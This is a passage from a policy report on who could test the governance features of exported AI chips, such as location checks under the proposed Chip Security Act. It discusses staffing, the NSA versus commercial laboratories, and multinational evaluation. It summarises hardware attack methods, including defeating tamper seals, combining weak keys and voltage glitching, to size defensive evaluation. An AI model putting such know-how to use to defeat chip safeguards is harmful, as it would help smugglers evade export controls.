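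### What depends on the tester and what does not

Much of what people admire in government evaluation comes from the terms on which the work is done. A few cases show this, because some of the terms differ while the kind of tester stays the same.

Voting machines are the most useful of these, because private laboratories both certified them and broke their security. The laboratories that certified them tested mostly against a checklist. At the House hearing, Douglas Kellner of New York's elections board said that the laboratory CIBER had not tested any of the security requirements for one widely used system. CIBER's chief executive, Mac Slingerlend, replied that CIBER had tested the software properly against the 2002 standard and that the standard may have been inadequate.

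That summer, California hired university researchers to attack three systems already certified for use in the state. *Overview of Red Team Reports* (Bishop, 2007) reports that they compromised all three. The 42 researchers on the review included Matt Blaze, who had found the weakness in the Clipper chip. They had the source code and documents, and were instructed to break the machines. The testers, their access and their goal all differed from those in the commercial laboratories' testing, so we can't tell from the result which change mattered.

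A fourth system, used in Los Angeles, allows a cleaner comparison. California had it attacked by atsec, a commercial laboratory accredited for both the Common Criteria and FIPS 140. atsec's *InkaVote Plus Red Team Security Penetration Test* (2007) describes six days of work by two atsec experts and one from the state's contractor. They used household chemicals and tools to remove and replace the tamper seals without leaving a trace. They also decrypted the disc that configures the machines for an election, and used an altered copy to switch off a check for spoiled ballots.

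An ordinary commercial laboratory thus found serious flaws within a week when told to look for them. Because the state was the client, the laboratory also had no vendor to please, so the test can't show how much of the result came from the new goal and how much from the change of client. It does show that private laboratories have the skill. The team ignored the safeguards that polling stations use, such as observers, so some of the attacks would have been harder on election day. Ignoring such safeguards is right when testing a chip that a hostile holder could attack in its own laboratory.

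The scope of an evaluation can matter more than who does it or what its goal is. IBM's 4758, a device that stores banks' keys, passed FIPS 140 at level 4, the highest level. Layers of mesh and sensors protected it against physical attack. The evaluation did not cover the banking software that ran on it. Murdoch and colleagues explain that this software let an attacker combine two weak keys, whose values a computer could find by trial and error, into one that the device accepted as strong. The device would then export its most valuable keys encrypted under a key the attacker knew. Government evaluators with the same scope would also have missed this flaw.

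An evaluation can start early without a government evaluator. The NSA sees a Type 1 design before anyone builds it because its rules require it, and a regulator could require an AI chip maker to bring in a private laboratory at the same stage. The regulator could also require the maker to give the laboratory access to source code, unlocked samples and the right to destroy chips. Orange Book evaluators had good access to the design but did little to attack the product, whereas smartcard laboratories do attack the product, despite their financial conflict of interest.

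The choice between a government agency and a private laboratory matters most for the tester's knowledge of secret attacks, its incentives, its capacity and how much it is trusted abroad. A private laboratory in the same country only partly reassures foreign buyers who distrust the agency, because the government may be able to put pressure on the laboratory.

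## Certifying governance features in AI chips

US chip makers may soon have to show that the AI chips they export have not ended up in forbidden countries. The requirement comes from the Chip Security Act, which congressional leaders have agreed to include in the annual defence bill. The June 2026 text lists several methods of checking on a chip but does not name anyone to test whether those methods work.

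### A rule within a year

Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan offered that text as an addition to the House defence bill. Under Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the Department of Commerce would start studying possible methods on the day the bill became law. It would have to report to Congress within 210 days, propose a rule within 270 and issue the final rule within a year. After that, every data-centre AI chip that a company exports would need a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether it has gone to a forbidden destination. Commerce could accept any of these:

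- regular audits or inventories at the customer's site
- regular statements that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-based company or another body that Commerce considers reliable
- signal-delay checks from a trusted server, using secure software or firmware
- any other method that can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

The amendment uses "attestations" to mean statements people make on the companies' behalf, not the signed reports a chip generates about its own firmware. Commerce could vary the required methods by region or company. It could also keep a register of chips abroad, with their locations and users, and require companies to report any chip whose location they cannot confirm.

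The amendment also says that nothing in it directs Commerce to require kill switches, or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware, which is slightly weaker than a ban. Another clause lets Commerce require "enhanced" mechanisms later, and officials might argue that these include new hardware. But the first rule must rely on techniques that are feasible on the day the bill becomes law, so in practice a signal-delay check would have to use whatever key storage and secure boot the chips already have. If evaluators then found that a chip leaked its key, Commerce could stop accepting signals from that model and send inspectors instead, but it could not quickly get a better chip.

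Commerce would not have to study tampering in depth until two years after enactment. Its report would then have to estimate the cost of defeating the mechanisms "at scale". This is the right estimate to require, because it distinguishes an attack that works on one chip from an attack that works on 10,000. But it would come late. If the president signed the bill in December 2026, the first rule would be due in December 2027 and the first estimate in December 2028, so exporters could rely on a location check for about a year before the government had to estimate the cost of defeating it. Commerce would then have up to two more years, until the end of 2030, to require stronger mechanisms.

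Much of the amendment depends on the words "reliable", "secure" and "significant confidence", but it names no laboratory, agency or test standard for assessing them. It also does not specify who would carry out the audits or pay the auditors, although the experience of Gujarat's factories suggests that both matter. Commerce could fill these gaps itself. It must consult the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and hear from hardware security experts, and the amendment does not stop it from defining "secure" by a published set of tests.

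Another gap is that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice. An owner who knows the date can bring the chips back for the day. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described layperson, pointed out this gap in an earlier committee version of the bill, which had the same wording on audits.

### The bill in December 2026

Senate leaders had planned since July to add the act and two related bills to their defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article posted by the Office of Senator Banks. One of the two, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The other would restrict exports of chipmaking equipment.

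On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to the plan. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), called this his first sign of support for the measures. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the leaders needed, and that they expected to release the final text within days. The text was still unpublished on December 4, so it may yet name a tester or a standard.

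The bill could also fail. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, gives at least a couple of the measures up to a 65% chance of passing. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thinks President Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wants its military spending.

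### Supporters, the industry and Nvidia's own tool

Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs all three bills, wants any chip that leaves the country to be "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to." A supporter writing in the Washington Examiner calls the act measured because it accepts physical checks as well as software. The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it in March 2026, saying that chip tracking was untested and might not be feasible. Allowing physical checks partly answers that objection, because auditors can count chips without new technology. But the association was partly right that the technology is untested, since nobody has published a serious attempt to defeat the location check on a chip held by a state.

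On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software, which covers more than 100,000 chips, lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips when the Commerce Department audits them. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's view that this is a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls. The announcement came a day before chief executive Jensen Huang was due in Congress. That week, Huang acknowledged to senators that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

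The tool is useful, but evaluators would have to examine its limits. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays CSET's estimate that signal timing can place a chip to within about 20 miles at best, a distance light covers in both directions in about a fifth of a millisecond. That is precise enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not neighbouring data centres. The tool relies on signed reports that Nvidia supports only in its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, so a regulator would need inspections or company statements for older models. Voltgrid News also repeats a warning that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted location.

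Nvidia has not announced when neoclouds must comply or what happens to those that refuse. Nobody outside the company has checked the figure of 100,000 chips, and without a total for all its chips in use, the figure does not show what share the tool covers.

### How outsiders test AI accelerators now

Outside reviewers already examine parts of AI accelerators, mostly to protect the owner from other parties. A manufacturer can get FIPS 140 validation for the block that holds the device key, but that validation does not cover the firmware that sends the chip's replies to a location server.

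Large cloud companies wanted more than this for the firmware in their data centres, and each used to commission its own reviews. In 2023 the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware, started a common programme called S.A.F.E. (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement). The device maker chooses and pays a reviewer from an approved list. The reviewer studies the firmware and publishes a short report with a digital fingerprint of the version it examined, so that a customer can check whether a device runs the same code. A regulator could adopt this use of fingerprints unchanged. As in other certification schemes, the maker pays its own reviewer, but this probably does less harm here because a cloud company that finds a bad flaw after a clean report can stop buying. A cloud company would have no such reason to stop buying if a location check failed,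 because the failure would not harm it.

The Common Criteria also have a protection profile for "dedicated security components", the parts that store keys and do cryptographic work for the rest of the device. This profile is of the newer type, which uses fixed tests, and does not require the months of open-ended attack that smartcard chips undergo at AVA_VAN.5.

Academic researchers with physical access to the hardware have repeatedly defeated confidential computing, a group of features meant to keep data secret even from a machine's owner.

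A profile for location verification would have to combine parts of these schemes. It could take the list of functions from the existing profile for security components, the attack testing from the smartcard scheme, and the published firmware fingerprint from S.A.F.E. It would also have to require testers to attack the whole path from the server's challenge to the chip's signed reply while the machine's owner is trying to cheat, which none of these schemes requires.

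### How many evaluators it would take

No government has published an estimate of the work involved, so the figures here rest on assumptions that a reader can change. Suppose eight companies each release two new AI chip designs a year that fall under the rule. That makes 16 evaluations a year. The uncertain number is the work per design. Other programmes give some idea of the range:

| Depth of evaluation | Evaluator-years per design | Evaluator-years for 16 designs |
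|---|---|---|
| Attack testing as for a new smartcard chip (three person-months) | 0.25 | 4 |
| Average at the Huawei centre in 2019 (39 staff, 42 product evaluations) | 0.9 | 15 |
| Assumed deep evaluation of an AI chip's governance features | 6 | 96 |
| As much effort as one OC4 attack (100 people for a year) | 100 | 1,600 |

The smartcard figure is too low, because an AI processor has far more firmware and more ways to reach the part that holds the key. The Huawei centre mostly examined software. The upper limit is the time a state attacker would spend, which evaluators need not match because they can read the source code and use unlocked samples. Six evaluator-years per design is a guess between these limits, and it could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

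Firmware updates add to the evaluators' workload. If manufacturers support each design for five years, 80 designs will eventually be in service at once. If each design gets one security-relevant update per quarter, evaluators would have 320 updates a year to check. At one person-month per update, that would take about another 27 evaluator-years each year.

The most effective saving is to evaluate less new material. Suppose four of the six evaluator-years go on the security block, meaning the key store, secure boot and signing circuit, and two go on the way the rest of the chip connects to it. If each company uses one block in all its chips and replaces it every two years, evaluators see only four new blocks a year instead of 16. The yearly load becomes

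4 × 4 + 16 × 2 = 48

evaluator-years, which is half of 96. The price of this saving is that one flaw in a block would then affect every chip the company had released in two years.

### Why money is the smaller problem

The best available figure for an expensive evaluation comes from the Pentagon's anti-tamper programme, where one weapons office expected to spend about $22 million on testing each of two protected technologies. Spread over a million chips, that is $22 per chip, or less than 0.1% of the price if each chip sells for $30,000. For a small company that sells only 20,000 chips of a design at the same price, it would be $1,100 per chip, or nearly 4%, which might keep the company out of the export market unless the government paid part of the cost.

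Sixteen such evaluations would cost about $350 million a year. Faisal reports that Nvidia alone earned $2.4 billion in one quarter from selling less advanced chips to China.

Delay costs far more than the $22 million fee. A company that sells a million chips at $30,000 each over a year takes in $2.5 billion a month. If certification holds up the launch by a month, it postpones sales worth more than 100 times the fee, and some customers may buy from a competitor in the meantime. Manufacturers would therefore gladly pay for more evaluators if that shortened the wait.

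But there may not be enough evaluators to hire. The Huawei centre grew from 25 people at the end of 2014 to 38 four years later, so 96 specialists would be about two and a half times its staff. At that pace, going from 39 to 96 would take more than 17 years. This comparison is pessimistic, since the centre could recruit only British nationals willing to work in Banbury, while a US programme could draw on private laboratories and a much larger population. Still, many of the people who can attack a modern chip already work for chip makers, smartcard laboratories or intelligence agencies.

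The supply of skilled evaluators is therefore the first limit on certification, and a shortage causes delays. If a team of 12 spends six months on each design, which is six evaluator-years of work, keeping up with 16 designs a year takes eight teams working year-round. Half as many evaluators could finish only eight designs a year, and the backlog would grow by eight every year. Any scheme for AI chips has to assign the few evaluators who are best at attacking hardware to the work where they matter most.

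### NSA evaluation and commercial laboratories

Commerce could ask the NSA to evaluate every chip directly. The agency probably knows more than any private laboratory about how a state would attack one, and it is used to joining projects before the design is final. It would also have an interest in the restriction working. For a few chips a year, this might well be the most thorough option.

The NSA would struggle to evaluate 16. It chooses work according to what the US government needs to buy, and it is already managing a large replacement of encryption equipment. The Pentagon's auditors have also questioned whether it has enough resources for its role in checking microelectronics. Even with shared security blocks, the task would need about 48 of its evaluators, plus those who check firmware. The agency's name on the certificate would also put off many foreign buyers. Direct NSA evaluation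 makes most sense as a fallback for a chip that the government considers unusually dangerous to lose.

Commercial laboratories could expand faster than government evaluators, and Europe's smartcard laboratories have the equipment and years of experience testing chips against attackers who physically possess them. For location checks that only need to stop ordinary smugglers, a laboratory certificate based on a demanding protection profile would probably be enough, and the Commerce Department could have it in place much sooner than a new government team.

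Commercial certification would be weaker against a state attacker. Laboratories work mainly from attacks they have seen or read about, so they would not know about attacks that intelligence services keep secret. Even the flaw behind EUCLEAK was missed in about 80 evaluations. The maker of an AI chip also has less reason than a bank's supplier to want a strict test. The Commerce Department could address this lack of incentive by assigning laboratories at random, pooling the fees and paying for repeat tests, as the regulator did in Gujarat, but that would not fill the gap in the laboratories' knowledge.

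### A government attack team for the critical parts

In a third arrangement, laboratories test the ordinary functions, the firmware and the connections within each chip, while a small government team attacks only the security blocks. The team also repeats a sample of the laboratories' tests without seeing their results.

With the numbers above, evaluating four new blocks a year at four evaluator-years each would occupy 16 government specialists. Repeating a fifth of the laboratories' 32 evaluator-years of work would occupy about six more. The table compares the staff each arrangement would need, excluding work on firmware updates.

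| Arrangement | Government evaluators | Laboratory evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| NSA alone | 48 | None |
| Laboratories alone | Only reviewers | 48 |
| Laboratories with a government attack team | 22 | 32 |
| The same, with a second state also attacking every block | 38, in two countries | 32 |

A team of 22 is smaller than the Huawei centre was, so recruiting it is realistic. It could be based in the NSA, in one of the national laboratories that assess nuclear seals, or in Commerce itself with access to NSA intelligence. A national laboratory seems best. It has the instruments and staff with clearances, and unlike the NSA it does not spy on foreign networks, though this difference may not reassure foreign buyers much.

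The team should have the power to fail a block, because the Huawei centre spent years finding faults that it could not force anyone to repair. Commerce could give it that power by rejecting location checks from any chip whose block had failed. Under the June text, the manufacturer could still use audits instead, so a failure would be expensive but would not end its exports.

Such a team could not be ready in time for the first rule. In Britain, new recruits to the Huawei centre waited about six months for clearance, and NIAP's validators needed 12 to 24 months to become proficient. If both figures applied and recruitment began in December 2026, the team would be ready between mid-2028 and mid-2029, well after the rule took effect. That is close to the December 2028 deadline for estimating the cost of tampering at scale, a task for which Commerce would also need people who can attack chips.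 It would make sense to recruit the team for that estimate and then keep it.

Until then, Commerce would do best to combine signal-delay checks with unannounced inspections, at least for large shipments to places where smuggling is common.

If the government team examines only the block and the laboratory examines only the rest of the chip, both may miss an attack that runs through the connection between the two parts, as happened with the payment terminals. The rules should make one evaluator responsible for the whole path. The laboratory is the natural choice because it sees the complete chip, but the government team would have to tell it which assumptions the block relies on.

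### The H20 dispute

All of these arrangements leave foreign buyers depending on American evaluators, or on evaluators who answer to the American government. China's response to Nvidia's H20 chip shows how such buyers may react. Nvidia made the H20 for the Chinese market, reducing its performance to meet US export limits. The Trump administration blocked its sale in April 2025 and relented in July. On July 31, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain what it called back-door security risks in the chip, and told the company to submit supporting documents.

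The Chinese regulator published no technical evidence. It instead cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, and American experts who had reportedly described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. The Chip Security Act had been before Congress since May. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors and soon afterwards published its general argument against kill switches.

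The accusation may have been partly tactical, since China also wants its companies to buy domestic chips. But Nvidia had no good way to refute it. Denying that a back door exists, or pointing to years in which nobody has found one, will not convince a government that expects the company to obey Washington. Beijing has kept up its opposition, and protested when the three bills moved into the defence bill in July 2026, as Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

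For export controls alone, Chinese trust matters less than the trust of buyers in countries such as Malaysia, India and the Gulf states. Under the AI Overwatch Act, Nvidia could not sell its best chips to China anyway. Buyers in the other countries can get American chips, but might start to look for alternatives if they believed that each chip reported to a foreign government. They would probably accept a chip that reveals its location, but would want to know that it reveals nothing else.

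### Evaluation by several states

Joint evaluation by the United States and the buyer's government could reassure foreign buyers. The United States needs to know that the chip's owner cannot defeat the location check, and the buyer's government needs to know that the chip has no hidden mechanism for reading data or shutting itself down. One evaluation can cover both, but the buyer has little reason to trust an American verdict on hidden mechanisms.

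Among allies, the EU's rule for encryption equipment is a workable model. A second state with the right expertise, such as France or Germany, would attack each security block again and publish its own conclusion. Each further state would add about 16 evaluator-years. The June amendment would let Commerce vary the mechanisms by region, so it could accept a European evaluation for chips sold in Europe without changing the rule elsewhere.

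When several states evaluate a chip, more people learn where it is weak. Any agency that finds a flaw may keep it secret for its own use. Even if every agency reports honestly, the risk of leaks grows with each state that joins. Including two or three states with experienced laboratories is probably worth the trouble, but a committee of ten would add delay and few new people to attack the chip during evaluation.

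Buyers without such laboratories could take part more simply by choosing the samples. Chips that a manufacturer hands over for testing may differ from the ones it sells. If the buyer's officials pick chips at random from a delivery and send them to an evaluator they trust, the manufacturer cannot prepare special chips for the test. A hidden circuit in the design would be in every chip, so a few samples could reveal it. But if someone had added the circuit to only one chip in a hundred, the evaluators would need to examine about 300 for a 95% chance of including an altered one, which is far too many to take apart by hand.

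Joint evaluation with China would be much harder, because each side would learn how to attack the chip. Nobody has yet shown they can secure a large processor against an owner who has the full design and years to work on it. Until someone does, an agreement with China to limit AI development would have to rely mainly on inspectors.

### Whether AI makes deep evaluation cheaper

Trained evaluators are the scarcest resource, and formal verification is the most promising way to let each one do more. The verifier writes a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property for every input covered by the proof, rather than testing the program on many inputs, and a computer checks each step of the proof. The Orange Book's highest class required proofs about a system's design, and few vendors attempted it because the work was so slow. The best-known verified operating system kernel, seL4, took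 20 person-years.

AI models now do much of the work of formal verification. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem had Claude, Anthropic's model, write proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs it had found. Because a computer checks the proofs, an evaluator doesn't have to trust the model that wrote them.

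The evaluator has to check what each proof establishes. The proof for one library, used with RISC-V processors, guarantees that single-threaded test programs built from it cannot crash because of a memory error on inputs up to a fixed size. A program can meet that guarantee and still approve an expired licence. Someone who understands how an attacker thinks has to decide which properties matter and state them correctly.

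Much of the code behind a location check is small enough to verify formally. A proof could establish that secure boot never accepts firmware without a valid signature, or that the chip signs a location reply only in response to a fresh challenge. Evaluators could also try to prove that a cryptographic routine takes the same time for every key. That proof would have failed for the software that EUCLEAK exploited, because its running time varied with secret values, and the failure would have pointed to the faulty step. A timing proof would not have caught ROCA, because its weak keys had nothing to do with timing.

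Chip makers have used formal methods on circuits for decades, especially since an error in the division unit of Intel's Pentium processor forced an expensive recall in 1994. AI that writes proofs for software should also be able to help with circuit designs, which engineers describe in code. But a hardware proof applies only to the design, so someone still has to check that the manufactured chips match it.

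Physical attacks are the bigger obstacle. A proof about firmware assumes that the processor carries out each instruction correctly. An attacker who disturbs the voltage at the right moment can make it skip the instruction that compares two signatures, so the proof no longer describes what the chip does. Proofs also do not show how much a chip's radiation reveals about its key. To test for either problem, evaluators need a laboratory and real chips.

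This limits how much work AI can save. Suppose half of the six evaluator-years per design goes on reading code and documents, and half on laboratory work. If AI cuts the first half by 80%, the total falls from 6 to 3.6 evaluator-years, and the yearly load for 16 designs falls from 96 to about 58. Even if AI did all the reading, 48 evaluator-years of laboratory work would remain. AI could also reduce the laboratory work by helping to plan attacks and analyse measurements, but someone would still have to prepare the samples and run the machines.

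### What attackers gain from the same tools

A hostile holder of the chip can use AI too, and may gain more from it than evaluators do. Evaluators start with the source code, while an outside attacker usually has to reconstruct the software from the chip. Thomas Roche spent much of two years on that kind of work before he could demonstrate EUCLEAK. If AI shortens it to weeks, attackers lose one of their main disadvantages relative to evaluators.

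The scoring table for secure chips shows the effect. The hypothetical attack on an AI chip's key earned 34 points, three above the threshold for high resistance. If an AI model replaced one of the two experts needed to develop the attack, the score would fall to 32. If clear AI guidance then let a competent technician, rather than an expert, repeat the attack, the score would fall to 30, and the same chip would no longer qualify as highly resistant.

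Timing also favours the attacker. Evaluators test a chip before it is sold, using the tools available that year, but a state that keeps the chip for five years can attack it with each new generation of AI models. Manufacturers can counter some of these attacks with firmware updates, but a smuggler will not install them, and they cannot repair a flaw in the silicon.

A correct proof holds for the properties it covers even as attackers' software improves, so verified firmware should stay secure longer than firmware that has only passed tests. Manufacturers would therefore benefit from proving as much of the firmware as they can before sale, so that the scarce human evaluators who test chips by attacking them can concentrate on the silicon.

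Certificates for AI chips should also expire sooner than the usual five years under FIPS 140. If evaluators repeated their main attacks every year with current tools, Commerce could lower its confidence in an older chip before a smuggler exploited a weakness in it. Commerce could then, for example, add inspections where it had relied on signals alone. Repeating existing attacks takes much less work than a first evaluation, and the results could contribute to the annual reports on tampering that the June amendment calls for in the three years after the first report.
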